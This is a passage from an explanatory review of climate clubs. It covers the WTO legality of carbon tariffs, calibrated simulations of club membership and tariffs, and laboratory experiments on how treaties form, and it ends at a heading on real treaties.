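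Mavroidis and Tarr believe a WTO panel would uphold their club, which includes a uniform surcharge of up to 10 percent on imports from outsiders. They cite a palm oil dispute between Indonesia and the European Union, in which the panel accepted that limiting greenhouse gas emissions helps to conserve an exhaustible resource. They also argue that the club's discrimination against outsiders is rationally related to its aim of net-zero emissions. Club members can choose any method of reaching that aim, because in an earlier case the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the United States for requiring shrimp exporters to adopt essentially the same turtle-protection programme as its own. Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that their proposal raises unsettled legal questions.

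Much of this disagreement concerns the tariff's purpose. A uniform rate looks arbitrary as a charge for the emissions from making each product, but applying it to all of a country's exports makes more sense as a way to persuade its government to cut all its emissions. Nordhaus's tariff is meant to persuade governments, but it would still treat a clean producer according to its government's policy.

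In *A Pragmatic Approach to Carbon Border Measures*, Meyer and Tucker (2021) expect a common carbon tariff to violate the WTO's basic rules, but argue that the climate crisis is too urgent for this conflict to determine the tariff's design. They recommend that countries renegotiate the rules and, in the meantime, use whatever flexibility the exceptions allow.

A ruling might not settle the matter. The Appellate Body no longer functions, so a country that loses a case can appeal "into the void", as Lydgate describes it, and leave the dispute unresolved. This could let a club keep an unlawful tariff and let outsiders keep retaliating.

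This uncertainty makes it harder to choose a threshold. If the ten countries in the example expected no retaliation, a threshold of five would be enough. But if only five ratified and the outsiders then retaliated, each member would get 16.5 but could get 20 by leaving, so the club could collapse. A threshold of eight works with or without retaliation, but the club then needs three more ratifications to start.

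## What calibrated simulations of climate clubs find

The tipping points in the last section depend on invented payoffs. Whether a 5 percent tariff outweighs the cost of a $50 carbon price for a real country depends on how much it trades, with whom, and how cheaply it can cut emissions. A calibrated simulation uses estimates of these factors. Economists collect data on each region's output, emissions and trade in a base year, and set the remaining parameters to fit that year or to match published estimates. Then they change a policy and calculate which regions gain and which lose.

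Like the theory, all the simulations below assume that governments act on their national economic interest. The data don't determine whether outsiders retaliate, who moves first or what counts as a stable club, so the modeller has to decide. Much of the disagreement between simulations comes from these choices.

### Forty-four versions of a club

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India, and used data for 2011. He took the costs of cutting emissions from a global climate-economy model and an engineering study by McKinsey. He used a trade model by Ralph Ossa to estimate how much income each region gains or loses when one region taxes another's exports. Estimates of climate damage to individual countries are so poor that he divided the global total in proportion to GDP.

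A club in this model sets a minimum carbon price for members and a uniform tariff on outsiders. The simulations cover 44 combinations of four prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) and 11 tariffs (0 to 10 percent). The price always equals the assumed global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, so simulations with a higher price also assume that emissions do more damage.

Fifteen regions can form 32,768 different clubs, counting the one with no members. Nordhaus calls a club stable only if no group of regions, of any size, could all gain by changing their membership together. This is stricter than the usual test, which considers only one country changing at a time. Checking every club against every other would take about a billion comparisons, so a computer program searches for a stable club instead. It picks a group of regions at random, making the members in it outsiders and the outsiders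 members. If every region in the group gains, the new club replaces the old one. The search ends when the program can't find such a group or when it returns to a club it has already tried.

Suppose, for example, that the United States is deciding whether to join a club when the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| US choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Total |
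|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, 4 percent tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4 percent tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Joining leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff and $44.1 billion better off with a 4 percent tariff. Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains by taxing the remaining outsiders, and the rest is the $15.6 billion that it avoids losing. The incentive therefore depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. If American trade with outsiders broke even, the gain from joining would fall to $7.4 billion.

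The same figures help explain why a high carbon price is hard to enforce. In this model, doubling the price doubles both the emissions cut and the average cost per ton, so the net cost of joining quadruples while the tariff penalty stays the same. The next table applies this rule to the American example, keeping the other members and the 4 percent tariff unchanged.

| Carbon price | Net cost of joining, before trade | Trade advantage of joining | Gain from joining |
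|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 2 | 52 | 50 |
| $25 | 8 | 52 | 44 |
| $50 | 33 | 52 | 20 |
| $100 | 131 | 52 | −79 |

The United States would stop gaining at a price of about $63.

In the full simulations, no region joins at any of the four carbon prices when there is no tariff. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent is enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secures more than 90 percent of the possible gain. At $100, some regions stay out even when the tariff is 10 percent. With medium tariffs, the global average carbon price is lower when the club requires $100 than when it requires $50. Most regions would rather pay the tariff than charge $100, and with few regions in the club, few levy the tariff.

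Regions with carbon-intensive economies are the hardest to attract. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joins in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, compared with 70 percent for the United States, 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. Regions would also disagree about the carbon price. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, China would prefer a price of $14, the United States $28 and the European Union $38.

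Nordhaus also started the search from the industrialized countries that had targets under the Kyoto Protocol, with no tariff, and every run ended with no club. This fits Kyoto's history, but it is weak evidence about why the protocol failed, because governments in the model consider only national income when deciding whether to join.

The results hardly changed when Nordhaus redistributed climate damage among regions or varied the most profitable tariff rate over a sixfold range, but they were much more sensitive to the cost of cutting emissions. This sensitivity matters in the long run because an efficient carbon price rises over time and the penalty for staying out does not rise with it. In *Dynamic climate clubs*, Nordhaus (2021) extended the analysis to many periods and found that neither a club nor rapid technological change could meet ambitious climate goals alone. An invention that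 lowers the cost of cutting emissions could make signatories leave in the basic model without tariffs, but it can keep them in a club because it reduces the cost of membership without reducing the penalty for leaving.

### What retaliation changes

To find out how much depends on retaliation, Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, used the same 15 regions, the same four damage estimates and tariffs from 1 to 10 percent. Their trade model is more detailed, with separate industries and energy prices that respond to policy. They tested every possible club by letting one country at a time reconsider its membership. The carbon price is not fixed in advance but reflects the damage to all members, as in the basic model, so it equals the full global damage only once every country has joined.

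| Global damage per ton | Tariff that sustains full membership, no retaliation | The same, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| $25 | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| $50 | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| $100 | 10 percent | More than 10 percent |

Retaliation barely raises the tariff needed to hold a complete club together. A country that left would face tariffs from 14 regions, and its own tariffs would recover only part of the loss.

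In these simulations, whether the United States gains by starting a club alone depends on whether other countries retaliate. With damage at $25 a ton and a 2 percent tariff, Nordhaus calculates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member, because it could put the tariff on imports from every other country. That more than covers the $8.2 billion cost of the higher carbon price. On the same terms but with retaliation, Hagen and Schneider find that a club of one would cost the United States about $10 billion and China about $30 billion.

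This partly answers Barrett and Dannenberg's objection that nobody could tell which game underlay the earlier results. At a low carbon price and without retaliation, the United States gains by joining whether every other region has joined or none has. With retaliation, joining becomes a coordination game, and having no club is a stable outcome in every case that Hagen and Schneider examined.

Without tariffs, the model has stable clubs that cover 32 to 58 percent of world GDP. These clubs are larger than the basic theory predicts, because exporters in member countries can pass some of the carbon price on to foreign buyers, but they cut emissions by only about 1 percent. If such a club introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated, it would usually collapse. It would survive, and could grow, only if the damage from emissions was $12.50 a ton, or if it was $25 a ton and the tariff was above 7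 percent.

In the published version, Hagen and Schneider (2021) conclude that trade sanctions work only after a sufficiently large club has formed. They add that a larger club can still leave the world worse off if the losses from disrupted trade exceed the climate benefits. In the draft, for example, with damage at $50 a ton, a 2 percent tariff and retaliation, the largest stable club cuts emissions by 5.8 percent but lowers world welfare by 0.02 percent of GDP.

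### Founders that move first

A club could avoid this start-up problem if a few large economies committed to it before other countries decided whether to join. Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour model this in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, using 2014 data on 18 industries in 13 countries, the European Union and five groups of smaller countries. The founders set a carbon price and trade freely with any country that adopts it. Members penalize outsiders with the trade taxes that most benefit members, and outsiders can retaliate with their own. For each set of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour calculate the highest carbon price at which every other country joins.

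| Founders | Highest carbon price that every country accepts | Cut in world emissions | Share of the efficient cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | – | About 14 percent | 33 percent |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6 percent | 45 percent |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0 percent | 68 percent |

The efficient cut, about 41 percent, would require a worldwide carbon price of $156.

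These results assume that the founders are committed to starting the club and keeping to it. The model explains only why the rest of the world would follow them. Such commitment is a large assumption to make about the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested carbon border taxes, another name for carbon duties. If every country already taxed its own emissions at the rate that suits it best, adding the best possible border taxes would cut world emissions by only another 1.3 percent, which is 3.4 percent of the reduction that free-riding prevents. One reason is that the tax depends on the average emissions of a national industry, so a firm can't lower its own bill by becoming cleaner. Border taxes also don't cover goods that countries don't trade, as Nordhaus argued. By reducing demand for fossil fuels, they also make fuel cheaper, so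 countries without a carbon tax burn more of it.

The same trade taxes achieve ten to twenty times as much when a country can avoid them by pricing carbon at home. Existing trade agreements might provide this leverage. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2026) finds that the countries that benefit most from such agreements also have higher trade-related emissions. A threat to withdraw market access would therefore put the most pressure on the countries whose cooperation matters most.

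### Countries that no tariff brings in

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour lower the carbon price until every country joins. A higher price with fewer members might be better. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) solves for the members, carbon tax and tariff that maximize world welfare. Participation is voluntary, so no country or group of countries must be able to gain by leaving.

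The best club sets a carbon tax of about $110 a ton and a tariff of about 50 percent on outsiders. It includes every country except Russia and some of its former Soviet neighbours, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria. World emissions fall by 38 percent. If free-riding weren't a problem, the best tax would be about $130, but several countries in South Asia and elsewhere would refuse to pay that much.

The excluded countries stay out because tariffs can do them only limited harm. For each country, Bourany compares the gain from dropping its carbon tax while everyone else kept theirs with the loss if everyone put a 500 percent tariff on its goods. The gain ranges from 1.5 percent of consumption in Europe to nearly 4 percent in Russia and the Middle East. The loss would be more than 5 percent in Europe and East Asia, but smaller in countries that trade less. Once a tariff has stopped nearly all of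 a country's exports, raising it further does almost no more harm. Russia's gains from trade in goods are too small to make up for the cost of a high carbon tax. Bringing Russia in would mean cutting the tax to about $50 for everyone, and world emissions would rise.

A penalty on what these countries export works better. In the main version of the model, outsiders can export oil and gas without paying a tariff. If the club taxed those exports at 30 percent or more, the producers would lose so much income that they would join, and the club could charge the full $130.

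Carbon tariffs fare much worse because they add little to the price of imports. The average dollar of goods involves about 0.3 kilograms of emissions, so a charge of $100 a ton adds only 3 cents, equivalent to a 3 percent tariff. To replace the 50 percent tariff, the club would have to charge imports about $1,250 a ton. If trade rules required the same carbon price for imports as for domestic goods, the best price the club could achieve would be $45 a ton, and many more countries would stay out.

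### Why the required tariffs differ so much

In Nordhaus's model, a club with a carbon price of $25 needs a tariff of 2 or 3 percent, while in Bourany's a club with a price of $110 needs a tariff of 50 percent. If the cost of membership rises with the square of the carbon price, joining the $110 club costs about 19 times as much. The two models roughly agree where their ranges overlap, since Bourany finds that a broad club needs a tariff of at least 5 percent to charge more than about $30.

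Nordhaus's and Bourany's models differ at high tariffs. In Nordhaus's equations, an outsider's loss grows faster than the tariff and has no ceiling, which is reasonable for tariffs of up to 10 percent but would be misleading at 50 percent. In Bourany's model, the loss levels off, so each further increase in the carbon price requires a larger increase in the tariff. A tariff below 50 percent would also be enough for most countries. The planner can set a higher one with little harm because so few countries stay outside and pay it.

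The models also differ in how much a carbon price cuts emissions. At $50, emissions fall by 36 percent in Nordhaus's model but by only 18 percent in Hagen and Schneider's, although the starting points differ slightly. If firms respond less to the price, members pay less in total, and a lower tariff can keep them in. This may be why a 10 percent tariff sustains full membership at $100 in Hagen and Schneider's model but not in Nordhaus's, though full membership at that price then cuts emissions by less than it would in Nordhaus's.

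Other differences concern the rules of the game.

| Simulation | Do outsiders retaliate? | Who moves first? | Who can reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | No | Nobody; the terms are fixed | Any group of countries |
| Hagen and Schneider | Modelled both ways | Nobody; the price depends on who joins | One country at a time |
| Farrokhi and Lashkaripour | Yes | Committed founders | Every country except the founders |
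| Bourany | Not in the main version | A planner | One country or a group |

The test in the last column affects whether a simulation can detect that countries are stuck without a club. If all countries would gain by joining together but none would gain by joining alone, having no club passes the one-country test but fails the group test. Nordhaus found a stable club in 38 of the 44 combinations, counting empty clubs, while in the other six the search cycled among clubs of similar size. This is good evidence that a well-designed club would last in this model, but much weaker evidence that governments acting one at a time would form it.

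The order of moves also explains why the club in Bourany's model can sustain a higher carbon price when outsiders retaliate fully than when they retaliate weakly. When outsiders respond with tariffs a tenth as high as the club's, the best carbon price falls below $100. But when they match the club's tariffs, the club can bring in every country at about $130 by threatening a 100 percent tariff. This is because the planner starts with a large club already in place, and a trade war costs a lone outsider more than it costs the members. Hagen and Schneider also allow clubs to start small, and the same escalation works against those small clubs.

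### Asking less of outsiders

A small group of founders might do better to demand less of other countries. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024), first-tier countries choose their own carbon price and threaten tariffs on any other country whose price is below a fixed fraction of theirs. With the United States and the European Union in the first tier, that fraction is 43 percent.

An ordinary club with only these two members achieves little, raising world emissions cuts from 7 percent of the efficient amount to 9 percent. Part of the problem is cost, because the two produce only 22 percent of the world's carbon dioxide. If they did all the cutting, a given reduction would cost 11.3 times as much as it would if spread efficiently across the world. If other countries charged even a tenth of the first tier's carbon price, that multiple would drop to 2.5, slightly lower than if China joined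 the two and the rest of the world did nothing.

The matching rule also gives the first tier more reason to act, much as a donor gives more when someone else matches the gift. When costs rise with the square of the cut, each ton that the first tier removes brings a further reduction elsewhere of

match rate × (emissions outside the tier / emissions inside it) × (carbon intensity outside / carbon intensity inside).

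For the United States and the European Union, this is about 0.43 × (78/22) × 1.4, or 2.1 tons, so for each ton they pay to cut, they get the climate benefit of about three. Iverson calculates that they would charge 60 percent of the efficient carbon price, compared with 11 percent if every country acted alone, and that world emissions cuts would reach 32 percent of the efficient amount.

The 43 percent match rate depends on an assumption rather than a model of trade wars. Iverson assumes that the most a first tier can demand without provoking retaliation is proportional to its share of world GDP. The two founders must also be able to threaten each other with tariffs to keep their own prices high. If they can't, the total falls from 32 to 16 percent.

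### Why the founders' markets matter more than their number

Hagen and Schneider find that when outsiders can retaliate, a club with tariffs needs members with well over half of world GDP to survive, which gives a rough size for the founding group. In their 2011 data, the European Union has 26 percent of world GDP, the United States 22, China 11, Japan 8, and the other 11 regions 33 combined. A club of those 11 would include most of the world's regions but fall far short of the required share, while the European Union, the United States and China together have 59 percent. In a summary of the published article, Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable.

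The same logic explains why carbon prices rise in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results, where going from one founder to three doubles the emissions cut. An exporter that loses access to a small market can sell elsewhere, but when the club buys a large share of the world's exports, the exporter has fewer other markets and must lower its price to keep selling to members. Iverson's model gives weaker support, because it builds the advantage of size into the match rate. Even so, GDP alone doesn't determine which countries lead in that model. The European Union could form a stable first tier with the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, though with small transfers all countries would do at least as well if it paired with the United States. China would do better in the second tier.

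The largest economies are not always the first to join. In Bourany's model, countries join in rounds, each entering once it gains from doing so. The European Union goes first, followed by China, the United Kingdom, Turkey and much of South and South-East Asia. The United States joins only in the third round, because it trades less relative to its size and so tariffs would hurt it less. Its market power would make it an especially useful founder, but also protects it if it stays out. Hagen and Schneider cite a 2017 study by Böhringer and Rutherford in which even a trade war was not a credible way to force the United States back into the Paris Agreement.

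## What laboratory experiments show

In the simulations above, each region works out its own interest correctly and acts on it. People may instead misjudge one another, get stuck with a bad outcome when a better one is available, or refuse a profitable deal because it seems unfair. To find out how often this happens, economists put paid volunteers in the position of the countries in the models.

### Treaties between students

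The volunteers are usually students who play anonymously at linked computers. Their instructions set out the payoffs without mentioning countries or the climate. For example, Barrett and Dannenberg's players handed in a red card to supply the public good and a black card to withhold it. The experimenters convert points into cash. In three of the studies below, students earned about €12 or €13 each.

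Experimenters set the payoffs, so they know what self-interested players should do and can compare that with what players actually do. They can also change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with real treaties.

But the experiments leave out a lot. A student decides alone, while a government answers to voters, industries and often a parliament. The stakes are only a few euros, and the groups of three to ten players are a poor guide to coordination among nearly two hundred countries. The software also makes players who join keep their promises, so these experiments, like most of the models, test participation and assume compliance.

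### Asking less did not attract more members

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the model in which countries choose how much to do. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, a player who contributed *q* points earned

10 × (total contributions of all ten players) − *q*².

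A self-interested player acting alone contributes 5, and if everyone does so, each earns 475. If all ten contributed 50, each would earn 2,500.

A hundred students played each of five versions. In the first there was no treaty. In the next two, players chose whether to join a coalition, and the software set the members' contributions. In one, it set them at the level that maximized the members' joint payoff, and in the other at half that level. In the fourth, each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. In the fifth, the same rule applied, but all ten players had to take part.

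| Version | Average members | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | – | 31 percent | 12 percent |
| Members serve their full joint interest | 3.5 | 27 percent | 20 percent |
| Members do half as much | 3.2 | 14 percent | 11 percent |
| Members propose minimums | 5.1 | 34 percent | 24 percent |
| All ten must take part and propose minimums | 10 | 35 percent | 58 percent |

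The model predicts three members in the second version, close to the actual average of 3.5. It also predicts that players without a treaty will gain nothing, but at first they captured nearly a third of the possible gain by contributing more than self-interest required. The coalition began to make a difference as these extra contributions declined.

The results were less favorable to modest treaties. With contributions halved, the model predicts that six players will join and capture 24 percent of the possible gain. In the experiment, about three joined and they captured 12 percent. But the incentive to join was small. By the payoff formula, a player who expected five others to join would earn 875 by joining and 850 by staying out, a difference of 25 cents, and players were paid for only one of the ten rounds. The experiment shows that incentives this small don't persuade people to join,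 but a modest treaty with more at stake for each country might do better.

More players joined when members could set the terms. In theory this should not matter, because the lowest proposal binds every member, so each does best to propose the contribution that maximizes the members' joint payoff. In practice, larger coalitions set minimums that were a smaller share of that contribution. On average, members contributed 83 percent of it, so these treaties were more demanding than the half-strength ones and still had more members.

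Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining felt less risky because members learned how many others had joined before making their proposals, and could propose less if there were many free-riders. But players were less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum, so deeper commitments still reduced membership.

The fifth version did best because nobody could stay out, but treaty negotiators can't force countries to join. The published article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), attributes the weaker results of voluntary coalitions to a trade-off between participation and commitment. The voting rule inside a coalition seems to matter less. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (Dannenberg, 2012) compared unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority, and found no significant difference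 in total welfare.

All the players in the 2010 experiment had the same payoffs. Dannenberg and colleagues warn that countries differ in wealth and in what they gain from the public good, which would make it harder to agree on a common minimum. Even among students with identical payoffs, some groups in the fifth version never agreed on a high minimum because a few players kept proposing low figures.

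### Thresholds work best when everyone is needed

In theory, a participation threshold makes each ratifier decisive. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players chose the threshold themselves. Seventy-two students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each player began a round with 10 and could give it up to provide a benefit averaging 4.5 for every player. If all six contributed, each earned 27 on average.

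In half of the groups, contributions after the third brought no further benefit, so the efficient treaty had only three members. Members then earned 13.5 on average, and outsiders earned 23.5.

A round began with a vote on the threshold. Players had a minute to pick a number from one to six and could see the others' choices change on the screen. The number with the most votes became the threshold. Players then decided one at a time whether to join, with a running count in view.

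| Result | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a treaty formed | 85 percent | 47.5 percent |
| Rounds in which a treaty formed with the efficient threshold | 68 percent | 23 percent |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5 percent | 68.7 percent |
| Share of possible gain captured | 80 percent | 32 percent |

The last row subtracts what players would have earned by doing nothing, which was 37 percent of the maximum in the first column and 54 percent in the second.

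When all six players' contributions were needed and the group chose a threshold of six, the treaty formed 82 times out of 86. When three contributions were enough, groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of the 120 rounds, but the treaty formed in only 28 of those 59. In another 31 rounds, groups required all six players to join, although three of the six contributions would be wasted. A member earned the same with six members as with three, so the only benefit of the higher threshold to members was that nobody got a free ride.

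Gerber and colleagues tested whether a lower participation threshold would make treaties easier to start. In their experiment, 196 students played ten rounds in groups of four. Each player had 20 points, and each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points. Treaty members had to contribute all their points. With no treaty and no voluntary contributions, each player earned 20 points. If all four joined, each earned 32. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the members earned 24 each and the outsider earned 44.

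| Players who must join | Treaty formed | Treaty formed with all four | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57 percent | 57 percent | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44 percent | 9 percent | 9.3 |
| All four, then three if that fails | 53 percent | 35 percent | 12.4 |

Lowering the threshold from four players to three made no statistically significant difference to how often treaties formed, but it reduced contributions. Free-riders did not benefit either. Players who stayed out under the three-player rule earned an average of 27.1, compared with 28.2 for the average player when all four had to join. A lone outsider earned a lot if the treaty formed, but it often failed, leaving nothing to free-ride on.

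Two thirds of the treaties formed under the third rule had all four members, and most formed at the first attempt, although in theory a player had reason to block the first attempt in order to be left out of the second.

Groups of four still failed to reach unanimity 43 percent of the time, even though no player could lose money by joining. If each player had decided independently, a success rate of 57 percent would mean that each joined about 87 percent of the time. At that rate, a group of ten would reach unanimity only about a quarter of the time.

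When McEvoy and colleagues' groups needed all six players to join, they did much better than Gerber and colleagues' groups, probably for two reasons. McEvoy and colleagues' players could see who had already joined, whereas Gerber and colleagues' players decided simultaneously. Full participation also raised average payoffs by 170 percent in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment, compared with 60 percent in Gerber and colleagues'. Governments usually ratify treaties in public and one after another, which is closer to McEvoy and colleagues' experiment.

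These results count against the argument that a lower threshold will bring in hesitant players who are able to join. They don't refute the main theoretical reason for setting a threshold below full participation, which is the risk that a player wants to join but can't, because neither experiment included such a player.

### Why players block treaties that would pay them

A player who refuses to be the third member of McEvoy and colleagues' three-player treaty gives up 3.5 on average and gains nothing. One explanation is inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. In a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, people who earn less than others feel worse off by

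α × (average amount by which the other players earn more).

α measures how much a person minds earning less than others, and is zero for someone who cares only about money. In a treaty of three among six players, three of the other five earn 10 more than a member, so the average gap is 30/5, or 6. Joining is worth 3.5 in money, but resentment of the gap reduces that value by 6α. A player with an α above about 0.58 would therefore prefer no treaty. If all six players must join, this resentment doesn't arise because there are no outsiders earning more.

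Players who had voted for a threshold of three caused 18 of the 31 failures under that threshold. McEvoy and colleagues show that this behavior can be consistent with inequality aversion. Such players would like a treaty of three to exist as long as they are not in it, so they vote for the threshold and then refuse to join when they are needed as the third member.

The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so players might also have refused in order to teach the others not to count on them next time.

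McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, reduced that motive by reshuffling the groups after every round. Their 160 students played 13 rounds in groups of ten. A treaty took effect once enough players had joined to make it profitable for the members, and everyone could watch the number who had joined. If the treaty failed, each player earned 8. The experiment varied the number of members needed and the gap between what members and outsiders earned.

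| Members needed | Member of the smallest treaty earns | Outsider earns | Treaty formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 96 percent |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | 87 percent |
| 3 | 11 | 26 | 75 percent |
| 6 | 11 | 26 | 62 percent |

When the gap was wider, the success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points at both thresholds, although members of the smallest treaty earned slightly more than before. Simple greed doesn't explain this well, because players could see when their refusal would end the treaty for everyone, including themselves.

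The data came from two universities, and each comparison of a narrow gap with a wide one also compares students at one university with students at the other. The narrow-gap students were at the Massachusetts university in one comparison and at the North Carolina university in the other, so a difference between the two student bodies could not have lowered the success rate in both.

A treaty of six was slightly less likely to form than a treaty of three, perhaps because six members are harder to assemble. This was another failed prediction, since inequality aversion alone should make the larger treaty more likely to form by leaving fewer outsiders to resent.

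Gerber and colleagues used the treaties that their groups formed to estimate how common such resentment is. They classified 50 to 56 percent of players as caring little about unequal payoffs, 19 to 25 percent as strongly averse to earning less than others, and 6 percent as also strongly averse to earning more. They could not classify the rest. In an earlier experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, by contrast, most players refused to set up an institution that left anyone out.

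But even a minority can block a treaty. In Gerber and colleagues' game, two players who hate earning less than others are enough to rule out a treaty of three, unless someone in the group also hates earning more than others. If a quarter of all players hate earning less, about a quarter of randomly formed groups of four will contain at least two such players.

Blocking an agreement in McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment also cost a player only the equivalent of 20 or 30 US cents. A government that blocked a valuable treaty would give up far more, so the experiments may overstate how often governments would block one. Still, McEvoy and colleagues think concern for equality might help explain why some real treaties require more ratifications than efficiency would.

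### Linking trade alone or by agreement

Tariffs on outsiders reduce the advantage of staying out, but in the tipping-point model they work only if enough countries join. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether players can get past the tipping point in an experiment with 600 students in groups of five. Each group first played five rounds in which trade and the public good were separate. It then voted four times on whether to link them and played five more rounds after each vote.

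Players kept their gains from trade if they didn't link trade to the public good. If they linked the two, those who supplied the public good traded freely only with one another, and outsiders always retaliated. In the version with small gains from trade, a player under linkage earned 2 by cooperating alone and 9 if nobody cooperated. If all five cooperated, each earned 14, and a player who stopped would get 13. Players therefore earned more by cooperating only if all four others did. With large gains from trade, they earned more by cooperating if three others did.

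In the unilateral treatment, one vote was enough to put the whole group into the linked game, but nobody had to cooperate in it. In the multilateral treatment, linkage needed three votes out of five if the gains from trade were large and four if they were small. If it passed, the players who had voted for it had to cooperate. The table compares the rounds after the first vote with those after the last.

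| Treatment | Groups that linked | Cooperation in linked groups | Average payoff, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trade gains, unilateral | 80 → 80 percent | 85 → 94 percent | 18.9 → 20.9 |
| Large trade gains, multilateral | 50 → 95 percent | 98 → 99 percent | 20.0 → 21.5 |
| Small trade gains, unilateral | 100 → 75 percent | 58 → 72 percent | 10.8 → 11.8 |
| Small trade gains, multilateral | 40 → 75 percent | 100 → 100 percent | 11.7 → 13.1 |

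Groups tried linkage sooner when one player could impose it (the unilateral rule) than when players had to agree to it (the multilateral rule), but they were also more likely to fail. In 15 of 18 cases, a group that failed to coordinate under the unilateral rule kept failing or gave up on linkage. Under the multilateral rule, groups that had not yet agreed to link lost less by waiting and often linked later.

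Over the whole experiment, the multilateral rule gave higher payoffs when trade gains were small. When trade gains were large, the rule's better coordination roughly offset its slower start, and the overall difference in payoffs was not significant. Even then, the worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule.

In a further treatment, linkage required a majority vote, but players who voted for it did not have to cooperate. This treatment did no better than the unilateral rule. The benefit came from the assurance that a known number of players would cooperate, which the majority vote alone did not provide.

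Many groups hesitated even though the theory implies that players can only gain by voting to link under the multilateral rule. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same in both games, while those who had played it expected a difference. This supports the earlier point that a threshold can make joining safe without convincing governments that it is safe.

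The way the payoffs were set made the experiment's results more pessimistic in one respect and more optimistic in another. Retaliation was automatic, although real outsiders might hold back, and players who kept the issues separate were guaranteed free trade, which real governments are not.

### When sanctions cost more than they bring in

Nordhaus expects members of a climate club to profit from their tariffs. In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) examined a harsher case, in which sanctions hurt both sides and the sanctioned country can retaliate. They recruited 315 students in Bologna, who played 30 rounds in groups of three made up of a small, a medium-sized and a large country.

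Each player had 12 points and could keep them or contribute them all. The large player's contribution gave every player 8 points, the medium player's 6 and the small player's 4. If all three contributed, each earned 18. But a player who faced no sanctions earned more by keeping the 12 points, whatever the others did.

Players could give up 1 point to sanction a player who had not contributed. The sanction took 8 points from a small player, 5 from a medium player and 2 from a large player. Sanctioned players could punish back on the same terms. Contributing left the small player 8 points worse off, the medium player 6 and the large player 4, so a sanction from one player was never enough to make contributing the better choice. Sanctions from two players were enough for the small and medium players and left the large player indifferent.

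The club combined two promises. Its members contributed if at least one other player joined, and they had to sanction anyone who didn't contribute. Casari and Tavoni tested these promises separately and together.

| Version | Cooperation | Earnings before sanctions | Earnings after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contributions | 43.5 percent | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Option to contribute only if another player does | 40.8 percent | 14.5 | 14.5 |
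| Option to sanction | 50.5 percent | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Both options, chosen separately | 51.6 percent | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Club | 56.5 percent | 15.4 | 13.7 |

The club raised cooperation by 13 percentage points compared with voluntary contributions, although the evidence for this increase is only moderately strong (p = 0.07). It also reduced players' earnings (p = 0.03), because the extra cooperation added 0.6 points per player per round while sanctions and counter-sanctions took away 1.6.

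Letting players make a conditional promise did not help by itself. Casari and Tavoni estimate that more than four in five of the players who used this option would have contributed anyway. The option protected them from being the only contributor, but it also prevented some contributions they would otherwise have made.

If every player had joined the club, there would have been nobody to sanction. Full cooperation was a possible equilibrium, but groups seldom reached it. Players chose the club strategy 593 times. In 221 of those cases all three players contributed, in 206 the club had a non-contributor to punish, and in the other 166 no club formed. About 60 percent of the players who chose not to contribute also chose to retaliate if punished. These results fit Barrett and Dannenberg's unilateral treatment with small trade gains, in which linked groups cooperated more but often earned little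 or nothing extra.

The small player bore most of the loss. Its earnings fell from 15.3 points with voluntary contributions to 12.8 in the club, barely more than the 12 it would have had if nobody had ever cooperated. The large player's earnings rose from 14.3 to 14.7. The experimenters chose sanctions that hurt small players most, which is a reasonable assumption about trade. A club whose tariffs enriched its members would show smaller losses overall, which is why Casari and Tavoni call their experiment a stress test. But the design favored the club in one respect, because the software made members carry out their promises to contribute and to punish.

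## What the record of real treaties shows

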